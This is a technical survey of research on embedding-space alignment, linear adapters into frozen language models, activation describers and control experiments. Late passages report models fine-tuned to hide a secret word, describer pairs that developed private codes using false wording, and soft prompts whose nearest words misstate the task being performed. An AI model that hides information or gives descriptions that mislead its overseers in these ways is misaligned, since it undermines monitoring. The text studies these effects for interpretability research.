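PMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

If two events occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 4, or about 1.39. The PMI is the same in photographs and captions, so a model trained on photographs and a model trained on captions should learn the same dot products.

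Real pictures and captions don't meet these conditions. Huh and colleagues point out that words may not convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can hardly express "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also found that more detailed captions agreed better with their pictures.

To measure agreement, they used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions:

1. For each picture, find the ten nearest pictures according to a vision model.
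2. For its caption, find the ten nearest captions according to a language model.
3. Count how many items appear in both lists and divide by ten.

If two of the ten match, the score is 0.2. The final score is the average over all the pictures, for the pair of layers where that average is highest.

Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that means strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 (10/1,023) for a given pair of layers. The agreement is therefore far above chance, but on average more than eight of the ten nearest neighbours differ.

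Huh and colleagues chose this measure after an early attempt with a global measure, which compares the similarities among all items, showed only a very weak trend. They argue that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be critical. That similarity matters for a linear adapter, because the same matrix has to map both to the right place. They also cite LiMBeR's linear map as support, although that map was trained through the language model's output.

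### Later tests of the hypothesis

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* identifies two reasons why larger models can look more alike than they are. Their vectors have more dimensions, which raises the chance level of global similarity measures, including Procrustes, for a fixed number of samples. They also have more layers, so a search for the best-matching pair of layers is more likely to find a high score by chance.

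To correct for both effects, the researchers shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and repeated the calculation each time, including the search over layers. They then counted only the amount by which the real score exceeded the usual score for shuffled pairs. After this correction, mainly the agreement about neighbours remained.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) finds that even this agreement is coarse. As the collection of pictures and captions grew, the proportion of items with the same nearest neighbour in both fell about 50-fold, compared with at most 2-fold between two models of the same kind of data. A larger collection is a harder test because it contains closer neighbours. In a small collection, the picture nearest to a photograph of a beagle may be any dog, and the nearest caption may also mention a dog. In a large one, the nearest picture could be another beagle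 in the same pose, details the caption may not mention. The paper concludes that the original result probably reflects shared broad categories.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only under the neighbour measure. It also notes that researchers disagree about what the models are supposed to be converging towards.

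Some objections are philosophical. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different embeddings share structure but rejects the Platonic account of it. It argues that representations can't converge on a probability distribution over events because such a distribution is not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that correlations can't determine what a vector represents when several different things would produce the same vector. These objections matter for claims about reality, but an adapter only needs the two spaces to match, regardless of why they do.

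The findings about pictures and text are discouraging for adapters. Shared categories would help a linear map separate dogs from buses, but would not be enough for it to place an individual photograph precisely.

### vec2vec: translation without pairs

Text encoders produce embedding spaces that are much more similar to one another. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated vectors from one encoder's space to another's without knowing which vectors belonged to the same text. They trained their method, vec2vec, on two unrelated collections of a million short passages each, with each collection embedded by a different encoder.

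Without pairs, the method can rely only on the shape of each collection. If both encoders produce a large cluster for sport and a smaller one nearby for medicine, the clusters suggest how to line up the two spaces. The system has a small network for entering and leaving each space, with a shared network in the middle. Several training objectives work together:

- **Matching the collection.** A second network learns to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to make them indistinguishable.
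- **Reconstruction.** A vector that passes through the shared network and back to its own space should be unchanged.
- **Round trips.** A vector translated into the other space and back should also be unchanged.
- **Pairwise similarities.** The dot products among translated vectors should be consistent with those in the target space.

A translator trained on the first objective alone could produce a realistic collection of vectors while giving a football report the vector that belongs to a recipe. In tests on one pair of encoders, removing either the round-trip or the pairwise objective lowered the share of correct matches from 91% to zero.

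Jha and colleagues scored each translation by finding the nearest of 8,192 real vectors in the target space and checking whether it belonged to the same text. For the Qwen encoder, they used 1,024 vectors. GTR, GTE, E5 and Granite are smaller, text-only encoders. The first texts in the table are search queries and Wikipedia answers, like the training data.

| Translation | Texts | Cosine with the correct vector | Correct vector is nearest |
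|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | queries and answers | 0.80 | 99% |
| GTR to E5 | queries and answers | 0.83 | 84% |
| GTE to Qwen | queries and answers | 0.50 | 92% |
| CLIP to Granite | queries and answers | 0.74 | 72% |
| GTE to CLIP | queries and answers | 0.62 | 0% |
| Granite to GTE | medical records | 0.85 | 8% |
| GTR to E5 | medical records | 0.82 | 1% |

Three of the encoders (GTE, E5 and Stella) are based on the language model BERT. Between any two of them, the nearest vector is almost always the right match even without translation, so these pairs don't test the method. For the other pairs of the five main text encoders, the method found the right text 82% to 100% of the time, while matching untranslated vectors did no better than guessing.

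This is the best evidence so far that different encoders' embedding spaces have similar geometry. The translator was trained without matched pairs, so it couldn't have memorised how to map individual texts. However, the encoders were all trained on text with broadly similar objectives, so the results don't show that a vector made from film ratings would align with any of their embedding spaces.

Cosine similarity is a poor measure of success, as the table also shows. From GTR to E5, a simpler matching method achieved the same cosine as vec2vec (0.83) but did not find even one correct text in a hundred. E5's vectors, like GPT-J's token embeddings, probably share a large common component. The translation into Qwen's space had a cosine of only 0.50 but usually identified the right text.

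vec2vec failed in several other ways:

- **Unfamiliar texts.** Between unrelated encoders, it found the right medical record 1% to 60% of the time. Medical records resemble one another, which makes the test harder, but tweets gave 53% to 100%.
- **Small collections.** With 10,000 vectors from one of the encoders instead of a million, it found the right text 1% of the time. With 50,000, it reached 81%.
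- **Unstable training.** In a test with unrelated encoders, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% within the time allowed. Jha and colleagues report the best of several runs for each pair.
- **Pictures.** The team translated captions from Granite's space into CLIP's and searched 5,000 pictures. The right picture was among the top 16 for 23% of captions, compared with 75% for CLIP's own caption vectors.

The picture result is still far above the 0.3% expected by chance. But CLIP had already learned to place pictures near their captions, so vec2vec could translate the captions without having to find a correspondence between vision and language.

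vec2vec's networks are nonlinear, so its success doesn't show that a rotation would be enough. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations for the same kind of alignment.

### SAEVerbalizer: carrying features between language models

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can use a translated vector, which matching the vector to the right text doesn't show. The test used features from sparse autoencoders. Each feature is a direction in a model's internal vectors, such as one for the word "forever" or one for words beginning with "gu".

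The team first fine-tuned the later layers of Gemma-3-27B to describe its own features. They add a feature's direction to the model's vectors at layer 16, and the model completes the sentence "The target concept is:". They then used the same describer for features from the 1-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, with a linear adapter in between:

1. Run the same ordinary web text through the small model and the original 27B model, both frozen.
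2. For each token, pair the small model's vector, taken about a quarter of the way through its layers, with the large model's vector at layer 16.
3. Fit the map A(x) = Wx + b to these pairs by minimising the squared error.
4. Convert a feature's direction v to Wv. The constant b drops out, because A(h + v) − A(h) = Wv.

The fit used more than 24 million pairs of vectors with at most a few thousand dimensions, so a close fit could not result merely from having too few points. The adapter's training used no feature descriptions.

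Another language model judged whether each description agreed with a reference explanation from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. The two samples differ in how strictly the team filtered the references. For comparison, the team fine-tuned each small model to describe its own features.

| Source of the features | Model that describes them | Agreement, standard sample | Agreement, strict sample |
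|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-1B | 17.6% | 14.7% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B, through the adapter | 18.2% | 17.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-4B | 37.6% | 39.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-27B, through the adapter | 32.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Gemma-3-27B | 52.3% | 56.1% |

The large model described the 4B model's features more than 80% as well as the 4B model itself did, and it did slightly better than the 1B model on that model's features. Learned triggers can't explain this. (The team did choose among a few saved versions of each adapter by their agreement scores on 200 other features, but that could hardly have taught the adapter a code.)

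The scores measure agreement with imperfect references. The team checked 200 random features from a related model layer by hand and found that only 11.5% had both a coherent pattern and an accurate explanation, so they filtered the references. The judging standard was also lenient, since any strong association between the two descriptions was accepted. Comparing each description with the reference for a different feature would show how much agreement arises by chance.

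The result is good evidence that an approximately linear map relates these models' internal spaces. But all three models belong to the same family and share a tokenizer, and the adapter connects their inner layers, so connecting a clinical-trial encoder to Llama's input space would be a much harder test.

### Correct distances can still be unreadable

Suppose someone learns to read Space A from the example with kittens and dogs, where the first number is 3 for cats and 1 for dogs, and the second is 1 for young animals and 2 for adults. If they apply the same rule to Space B's vector for "dog", (−2, 1), they will conclude that the animal is young and is neither a cat nor a dog. Both conclusions are wrong, even though every distance in Space B is correct.

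A frozen language model is also sensitive to rotations of its input. If one of its layers multiplies its input x by a matrix M, then rotating all the inputs by W changes the result from Mx to MWx. Replacing M with MWᵀ would restore the original result, since WᵀW = I, but M is fixed in a frozen model. Matching distances show that a suitable rotation exists, but identifying it requires other information, such as paired examples.

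BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2VEC-GEN*, provide a striking example of vectors that work well for comparing texts but that a language model can't read. Their system makes an embedding of the answer a frozen language model would give to a query, without generating the answer. It adds ten trainable tokens to the query and uses the model's final vectors at those positions in two ways:

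- **Alignment.** Two small networks convert the vectors, and the system averages the results into one embedding ê. Training minimises ‖e − ê‖², where e is a separate encoder's embedding of the model's actual answer.
- **Reconstruction.** The outputs of the first small network go back into the frozen model as soft prompts, and training makes the model reproduce its answer from them.

In tests with Qwen3-4B, the team removed each objective in turn. The second column gives the average score on ten embedding tasks, such as search and classification. For the last column, GPT-4.1-mini judged on three datasets whether the text decoded from the vectors was a valid response to the query.

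| Training objective | Score on embedding tasks | Valid text |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and reconstruction | 67.9 | 81–83% |
| Alignment only | 67.5 | 0–1% |
| Reconstruction only | 43.1 | – |

Without reconstruction, the embeddings were almost as good for comparing texts, but the language model could extract almost no meaning from the vectors. For the query "what is artificial intelligence", it began to solve a problem about pairs of numbers whose sum is divisible by 4. The output was fluent, which is consistent with the prior explanation, but unrelated to the query.

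The ablation doesn't fully isolate the effect of distances. The alignment objective constrains the average that the second network outputs, but the frozen model receives the ten vectors that the second network takes as input, so those vectors may not have had the right distances. The result does show that a system can learn an excellent embedding without its intermediate vectors becoming readable.

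SAEVerbalizer's adapter avoids this problem because its targets are vectors that the 27B model computed from the same tokens. Fitting the adapter to these targets determines the orientation of its outputs as well as the distances between them, so the later layers receive directions in roughly the form they were trained to describe.

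## Control experiments on what the adapter, the vector and the model each contribute

A correct description of a film could come from the adapter, the film's vector or what the language model already knows about films. A control experiment changes one of these, keeps the others fixed and measures how far the score falls. The work on the film and clinical-trial systems includes few such controls, so most of the evidence comes from related research, especially on language models that describe their own internal vectors.

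### An adapter with one scale and one bias

In SelfIE (2024), a researcher runs a text through a language model, copies the vector at one position in one layer, and puts it in place of a word in a new prompt, "What is the meaning of '…'?" The same model then completes the sentence "The meaning of '…' is". Patchscopes (2024) generalizes SelfIE by letting the researcher choose where to copy the vector from, where to insert it, the new prompt, and a function f that may alter the vector before it is inserted.

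Without training, f usually multiplies the vector by a constant. Different vectors need different constants, and a wrong one doesn't produce an obvious error. For a vector related to event handlers (code that runs when, for example, a user clicks a button), the model's answers included "a small hill or mound of earth" and a formal meeting.

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, trained f and kept the model frozen. Each training example paired one of the model's own vectors with a short label. They used two kinds of vector:

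- **Sparse autoencoder features.** A language model had labelled each feature's direction on the basis of texts that activate it.
- **Topic vectors.** The team ran prompts such as "Tell me about factorials" through Llama 3.1 8B, took the vector at the end of the prompt in layer 19, and subtracted the average over about 50,000 Wikipedia topics.

These vectors have 4,096 coordinates, like the model's token embeddings, and come from the same network, so even passing them on unchanged is a reasonable adapter. A film vector's coordinates have no such relation to the model's, so its adapter needs a matrix to connect them. The table shows the average loss per token on the labels of features left out of training.

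| Adapter | Formula | Trained numbers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | h | 0 | 4.83 |
| One scale | αh | 1 | 4.54 |
| One scale and one bias vector | αh + b | 4,097 | 1.79 |
| The same plus a low-rank term | αh + UVᵀh + b | 528,000 | 1.62 |
| Full matrix and bias | Wh + b | 16.8 million | 1.74 |

A loss of 4.83 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.8% for the correct token, and a loss of 1.62 to about 20%. The full matrix largely memorised the labels, reaching a loss of 0.64 (about 53%) on its training features but doing worse than the low-rank version on new ones.

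Adding the bias lowers the loss by 2.75, about 85% of the total improvement of 3.21. The bias is the same for every feature, so it can't distinguish one from another. It works as a soft prompt that makes the model write the kind of text found in the labels. Pepper and colleagues isolated its effect by giving the adapter a vector of zeros, which reduces αh + b to b. With an adapter trained on one set of features, the model then produced "references to specific locations and their characteristics", and with one trained on Wikipedia topics, it produced "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin".

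Detailed text counts in an adapter's favor only if the details are right for the entity in question, as the composer example shows. GPT-J's default definitions of empty points were vague, but training can replace a vague default with one as detailed as the training texts.

Another experiment separated style from content. The team put all the training labels in capital letters, trained a new scale-and-bias adapter, and multiplied the input vectors by different amounts. To score a description, they had the model write short texts from it and counted how many activated the feature.

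| Multiplier | Descriptions in capitals | Texts that activated the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 13% |
| 1.3 | 99% | 41% |
| 2.1 | 80% | 43% |
| 5.5 | 1% | 25% |

When the input vector is small, the bias dominates, and the model writes in the trained style but gives little information about the feature. When the vector is very large, the output loses that style and becomes less accurate. The best descriptions need contributions from both the bias and the vector.

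The 85% figure is therefore a share of the loss, not of the information. A description that was the same for every topic would identify the right one out of 50,000 about once in 50,000 attempts. With the best of six descriptions, the scale-and-bias adapter identified 79.4% of held-out topics, compared with 1.3% for untrained SelfIE. The topic-specific information must have come from the vector, but the model could express it reliably only with the bias. The adapter comparison also lacks a version with a trained bias and no vector, whose loss would show directly how much the vector adds.

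### Why a full matrix suits topics and transfers badly

On topic vectors, the full matrix did best. It did not keep its advantage when the same adapters had to describe sparse autoencoder features.

| Adapter, trained on topics | Topics identified | Texts that activated the feature |
|---|---|---|
| None (SelfIE) | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| One scale and one bias vector | 79.4% | 39.3% |
| Full matrix and bias | 93.7% | 22.1% |

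For features, the trained matrix was worse than no training. Pepper and colleagues trace this to the number of directions the vectors occupy. More than 90% of the variation among topic vectors lies in about 200 dimensions. Training on them therefore mainly determines what W does to those 200 directions, which takes about 819,200 numbers (200 × 4,096). It barely constrains what W does to the other 3,900 or so directions, nearly all of which the features use. A single scale avoids this problem because it treats every direction alike.

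The number of dimensions is a better explanation than the number of labels for why the matrix memorised features and not topics. Each topic had about 17 labels and each feature had one, but when the team trained on one label per topic and on six labels per feature, the matrix still generalised to new topics and still overfitted the features.

A film adapter has to use the matrix, so it runs this risk whenever the new films vary along directions that hardly varied in training. The same problem could limit *ctELM* outside clinical trials, since trial abstracts probably fill only a small part of their encoder's space.

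The scale-and-bias adapter also provides evidence about geometry, because it can only rescale each vector and add the same constant to all of them. It can't learn triggers by mapping each topic to whichever input happens to produce the right words. A frozen model can evidently use directions from its own layer 19 at its input, which fits the finding that image vectors enter a model already resembling the text vectors of its middle layers. This is a strict form of the similar-geometry explanation, in which the spaces match without even a rotation. But the match is between two layers of one network, so it is weak evidence about film ratings.

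### One vector has room for far more than a film

A single input vector can control much more text than an adapter needs. Kuratov and colleagues optimised vectors that each held up to 1,568 tokens, and also calculated an upper limit. An input vector for Llama-3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,256 carries up to 17 bits, so no method could store more than about 3,860 arbitrary tokens in one vector. The optimised vectors supplied about 4,900 bits, roughly 7% of the vector's capacity.

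Identifying one of the 62,423 MovieLens films takes only 16 bits. One vector can hold about 300 times that much information, so capacity alone can't explain why an adapter fails or succeeds.

Exact reproduction also doesn't require the vector to share any meaning with the text. The method could store random words too, which suggests this. Kuratov and colleagues found further evidence when they optimised several vectors for the same 64-token passage from different random starting points. The cosine between two such vectors was almost never above 0.8, and the values overlapped considerably with those for vectors of different passages. When they tested points on the straight line between two vectors that each reproduced the passage perfectly, every line they examined had points that reproduced it with errors. If the vectors represented the passage's meaning, one would expect the points between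 them to represent it too.

Tarasov and colleagues ran an experiment closer to an adapter. They wrote the input vector as e = Wz + b, where each text has its own z, a list of 256 numbers, and all texts share W and b. This is a linear adapter whose "domain embeddings" are free to change. When they trained W, b and z together on 50 book passages, the 1.7-billion-parameter model SmolLM2 could reproduce an average of 742 tokens perfectly. They then froze W and b and optimised only z for 50 new passages, and the average fell to 8.7 tokens.

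This result limits the flexible-decoder explanation. A frozen model can decode an enormous range of vectors, but an adapter that exploits this for its training examples doesn't automatically acquire a code for new ones. An adapter that describes held-out films well must have found some regularity. (Fifty passages may have been too few to reveal a general code, and exact wording is a much harder target than a film's plot.)

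The language model also affects how much information can be recovered from a vector. Tarasov and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B down to its first few layers, trained it briefly to recover lost performance, and measured how many tokens one vector could hold. A vector held 119 tokens with one layer, 625 with eight and 774 with all 36. The vector's length stayed the same, so part of its apparent capacity comes from the model's ability to decode it.

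They also included a control that adapter studies could use. On a multiple-choice test of how a short text continues, adding an optimised vector to the prompt cut Llama-3.1 8B's score from 61.9% to 40.8%. On a test that required the model to write its answers, the optimised vector reduced accuracy almost to zero while a random vector left it nearly unchanged, so the harm came from what optimisation had put into the vector. When the researchers stopped the rest of the text from attending to the optimised vector in the first several layers, the model's normal accuracy returned, but it could no longer reproduce the passage.

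### Soft prompts with misleading neighbours

If a vector can trigger a text without sharing its meaning, its nearest words may be misleading as well. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, demonstrated this with GPT-2 and five classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They trained soft prompts to minimise

task loss + γ × distance from a chosen text

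The chosen texts were unrelated to the task, either instructions for other tasks or random sentences from the web. With γ = 0.01, the words nearest to the trained vectors overlapped with the chosen text by about 94% on average, and accuracy fell by less than 2% compared with an unrestricted soft prompt. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9%. When the chosen text was an instruction, someone who looked up the nearest words would have read an instruction for a different task from the one the model carried out.

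This is possible because, in a high-dimensional space, each token's embedding is the closest one for a large region of vectors, and the model can respond very differently to different vectors in that region. Khashabi and colleagues found the effect stronger in larger models and with longer prompts. With prompts of only four vectors, they couldn't get the overlap above 60% without losing accuracy.

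The experiment proves that misleading vectors exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary training finds them, because the team started each search at the unrelated text and penalised moving away from it. An adapter also has less freedom than these searches, since it must produce thousands of vectors with one set of weights. Still, the result is a good reason to test how a mapped vector affects the model's answers, as well as which words lie near it.

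### Describers that answer from their own knowledge

The controls so far test the adapter and the vector. The contribution of what the language model learned in training is harder to isolate, because a model that identifies an entity can output many true facts about it that the vector doesn't contain.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li and colleagues studied describers, which are language models that put a target model's internal vectors into words. Privileged information is whatever the vectors reveal beyond the text that the target model read. On standard factual questions, Llama 3 matched the better describer's 64% when given only the text. Ministral, another 8-billion-parameter model, scored 68% from the text alone, compared with 61% for the describer.

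A describer could match the text-only score by recovering the text from the vectors (text inversion) and then answering from that text. To test whether this was feasible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama 3's vectors. They gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama 3, which again answered 64% of the questions correctly.

Their main experiment used facts that the describer couldn't already know. They invented people with six attributes, such as a country, a favourite food and a favourite sport, and fine-tuned the target model on biographies of these people. The describer then received vectors from a prompt that mentioned a person. The table shows accuracy with Llama 3, averaged over the six attributes.

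| Facts about the invented people | Text alone | Patchscopes | Fine-tuned describer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical for the person's name | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled among the people | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Invented people and invented attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The fine-tuned describer's 33% looks like a success until one compares it with the second row. When a person's name no longer hinted at the answers, the score fell to 4%. The describer even did better against the original, stereotypical facts than against the shuffled facts that the target model had learned. (Patchscopes' 12% is probably inflated, because an answer counted as correct if it appeared in any of about 32 attempts.)

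The zeros in the last row are harder to interpret because the vectors given to the describer may not have contained the invented facts, even though the target model had learned them. A later version used 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. A simple linear classifier trained on the vectors averaged about 25% accuracy, compared with at least 10% for guessing, so the vectors contained some information about the facts, but not much.

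In a more damaging reverse experiment, Li and colleagues trained the describer, but not the target model, on facts about the invented people. If the describer had been faithful, it should have done no better than guessing, but it averaged 27%, compared with 24% when both models had learned the facts. The describer seems to have used the names to retrieve facts from its own training.

The same effect could inflate the results of Pepper and colleagues' test of hidden reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B completed sentences such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", and the team checked whether descriptions of its internal vectors mentioned the unstated name, in this case Plato. The name appeared for 91% of 500 sentences with the trained adapter, compared with 56% for untrained SelfIE. But a vector could have encoded only *The Republic*, with the model adding the author's name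 while generating the description. The team also generated 6,400 descriptions per sentence and counted a single mention as a success. Searching for the same name in descriptions of other sentences' vectors would show how often it appears by chance.

### Replies from researchers who train describers

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) replied to this critique in *Activation Oracles* with describers trained on about a million varied examples. They built their own version of the shuffled test, with 100 invented people. The describers were trained only on vectors from the original models, not the copies fine-tuned on the biographies. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with it. For Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%, though additional kinds of training data made no clear difference for that model.

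Karvonen and colleagues argue that 14% should not be compared with 100%. Their fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions about the people but did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes or no, so the facts may not be firmly represented in the vectors. This is reasonable, but their test lacks a baseline with another person's vectors, which would help show how many answers the describer could get right by guessing. Pizza, for example, is a good guess for anyone's favourite food, and training may have taught the describer to guess in the right form.

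Their secret-word test is more convincing. They used 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to hint at a word such as "moon" without ever saying it. The describer named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on internal vectors. The prompts did not contain the word, so the describer could not have found it by reconstructing them. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reported a similar result with other describers, which named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions in fine-tuned copies they had not trained on. However, if those positions included the model's hints, a describer could have inferred the word from reconstructed text.

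Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their describers often guess wrongly without expressing doubt. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the released Qwen3 versions and attributes many of their apparent successes to text inversion, which much of their training rewards. A forum version of the critique, *current activation oracles are hard to use*, gives an example in which the target model was counting ways to arrange plates in a circle. The describer took the general subject of arrangements from the vector, but filled in the details from a textbook exercise of the same type, about the letters of "BANANA". *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) agrees that text inversion makes describers hard to evaluate and proposes better conversational data and vectors from several layers as a partial remedy.

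Another approach checks the description by turning it back into a vector. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a describer together with a second model that reconstructs the original vector from the description. This resembles semantic consistency, except that both models are trained. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) shows, in an artificial setting where the truth is known, that such pairs consistently developed private codes, in which false wording helped the second model reconstruct the vector. A fixed encoder like ELM's can't learn its part of such a code, but a close match between the original and reconstructed vectors still doesn't prove that the description is true.

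*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a control that a describer can't easily pass with general knowledge alone. It combines the vectors of three words by arithmetic, as in "king − man + woman", and has a describer put the result into words. The two added words appeared in 27–34% and 45–78% of the descriptions, while the subtracted word almost never appeared. "King" and "man" are related, so a describer that picked up only the general subject should have mentioned both, which means this one must have responded to whether the vector was added or subtracted.

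### Noise in place of brain signals

Research on turning brain activity into text shows most clearly what happens without controls. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A trained network converts the recording into inputs for a language model, which writes the sentence the person was reading or imagining. The design has the same parts as a film adapter, but the signal is much weaker.

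Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, fed EEG-to-text models random noise and found that they could score about as well as with real recordings. Many earlier evaluations had also used teacher forcing, which shows the model the correct preceding words before each prediction. After "She was born in New", a language model will probably write "York" regardless of the EEG recording.

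Researchers have since used noise in two different ways. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) replaces the recordings with noise during both training and testing. It covers eight systems with a wide range of designs and concludes that scores on the standard benchmark mainly reflect the language model's prior. Training and testing on noise, like training Frozen on black pictures, measures the best score a system can reach when its input contains no information.

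*Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2025) instead trains a model on real recordings and uses noise of the same scale and variance only at test time, which shows whether the trained system depends on its input. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (2026) reports that an earlier model scored the same on real recordings and noise, while its own system produced gibberish from noise and recovered almost none of the content.

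A collapse like that shows that the input matters, but not that the system extracts any meaning from it. Noise is unlike any real recording, and a network can fail on unfamiliar input for many reasons. A better control pairs real recordings with the wrong sentences, so that only the pairing changes. *RAG-based EEG-to-Text Translation Using Deep Learning and LLMs* (2026) shuffles its recordings this way and compares the results with those from correctly paired recordings for each person.

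### A test for a film adapter

These lessons can be combined into one test. Suppose a team has a frozen language model, a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of the 62,423 films, and a linear adapter trained on all but 1,000 of them. For each held-out film, they write a question about its plot or setting with four possible answers. The system answers from the vector under five conditions:

1. **Real:** the film's own vector.
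2. **Same genre:** the vector of another film of the same genre and decade.
3. **Any film:** the vector of a film chosen at random.
4. **Mean:** the average of all the training films' vectors.
5. **Zero:** a vector of 1,024 zeros.

The last two conditions are easy to confuse. If w̄ is the mean vector, the adapter's output for a film is

f(w) = Aw + b = A(w − w̄) + (Aw̄ + b)

Only the first term depends on the film. The mean vector leaves only the second term. The zero vector leaves only b, which equals the second term only if the vectors average to zero. Text encoders often give all their vectors a large common component, so Aw̄ may be large, and b alone may then be an input unlike any the model received during training. An adapter that first rescales its input to length 1 can't take a zero vector, because that would mean dividing by zero.

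The percentages below are invented to show what different results would mean. Random guessing would give 25%, but a model that answers based on what films are usually like might reach 45%.

| Real | Same genre | Any film | Mean | Zero | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | The answers come from the prior |
| 70% | 67% | 38% | 45% | 45% | The vector conveys genre and period but little else |
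| 70% | 47% | 38% | 45% | 45% | The vector conveys details of the film |
| 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 27% | The answers come from the prior, and the zero vector disrupts the model |

In the third row, a random film's vector gives a lower score than the mean because the random vector misleads the model. If the question is about a western and the vector belongs to a space adventure, the model will choose the spaceship. The drop from 70% to 38% therefore exaggerates how much the right vector adds, and the difference between 70% and 45% is a better measure. Similarly, in the benchmark where swapping the pictures lowered the score by about a third, some of the drop may have come from misleading pictures.

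The last row shows why a zero vector shouldn't be the only control. A team that compared only the real and zero vectors would see a fall from 45% to 27% and might conclude that the adapter conveys information about films.

The mean vector is also an imperfect control because the model never trained on it. The team should also train a soft prompt on the same questions and answers, without any film vectors. If the soft prompt reaches 55%, the real vector adds 15 points rather than the 25 measured against the mean vector.

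The team should repeat the shuffles several times, average the results for each film and compare that average with its score with the real vector. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) also recommends reporting confidence intervals and effect sizes. If swapping a vector changes whether the answer is right for 30% of the 1,000 films, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.3/1,000), or 1.7 percentage points. A gap of 25 points would be clear, but the three-point gap between "real" and "same genre" in the second row could be chance.

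None of these conditions can separate the similar-geometry explanation from the flexible-decoder explanation, because the right vector should help under both. Separating them requires new training runs. If the team gives every film a random vector and retrains, the score on held-out films should fall to the level of the prior. Rotating all the film vectors by the same matrix Q would not be a useful control, because a linear adapter can undo the rotation by learning AQᵀ instead of A, so its best possible score would stay the same. A more informative control would fit the adapter by least squares to the language model's own vectors for film descriptions, without training through the model's answers. Success on new films would then be evidence of similar geometry.

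The team should also compare well-known films with films released after the language model's training data ended. For a famous film, the vector may only need to identify the film, because the model can recall the plot, whereas the plot of a new film has to come from the vector. If accuracy were 85% for famous films and 50% for new ones, with 45% for the mean vector in both groups, most of the detail that seemed to come from the vector would come from the model's own knowledge of films it recognised.
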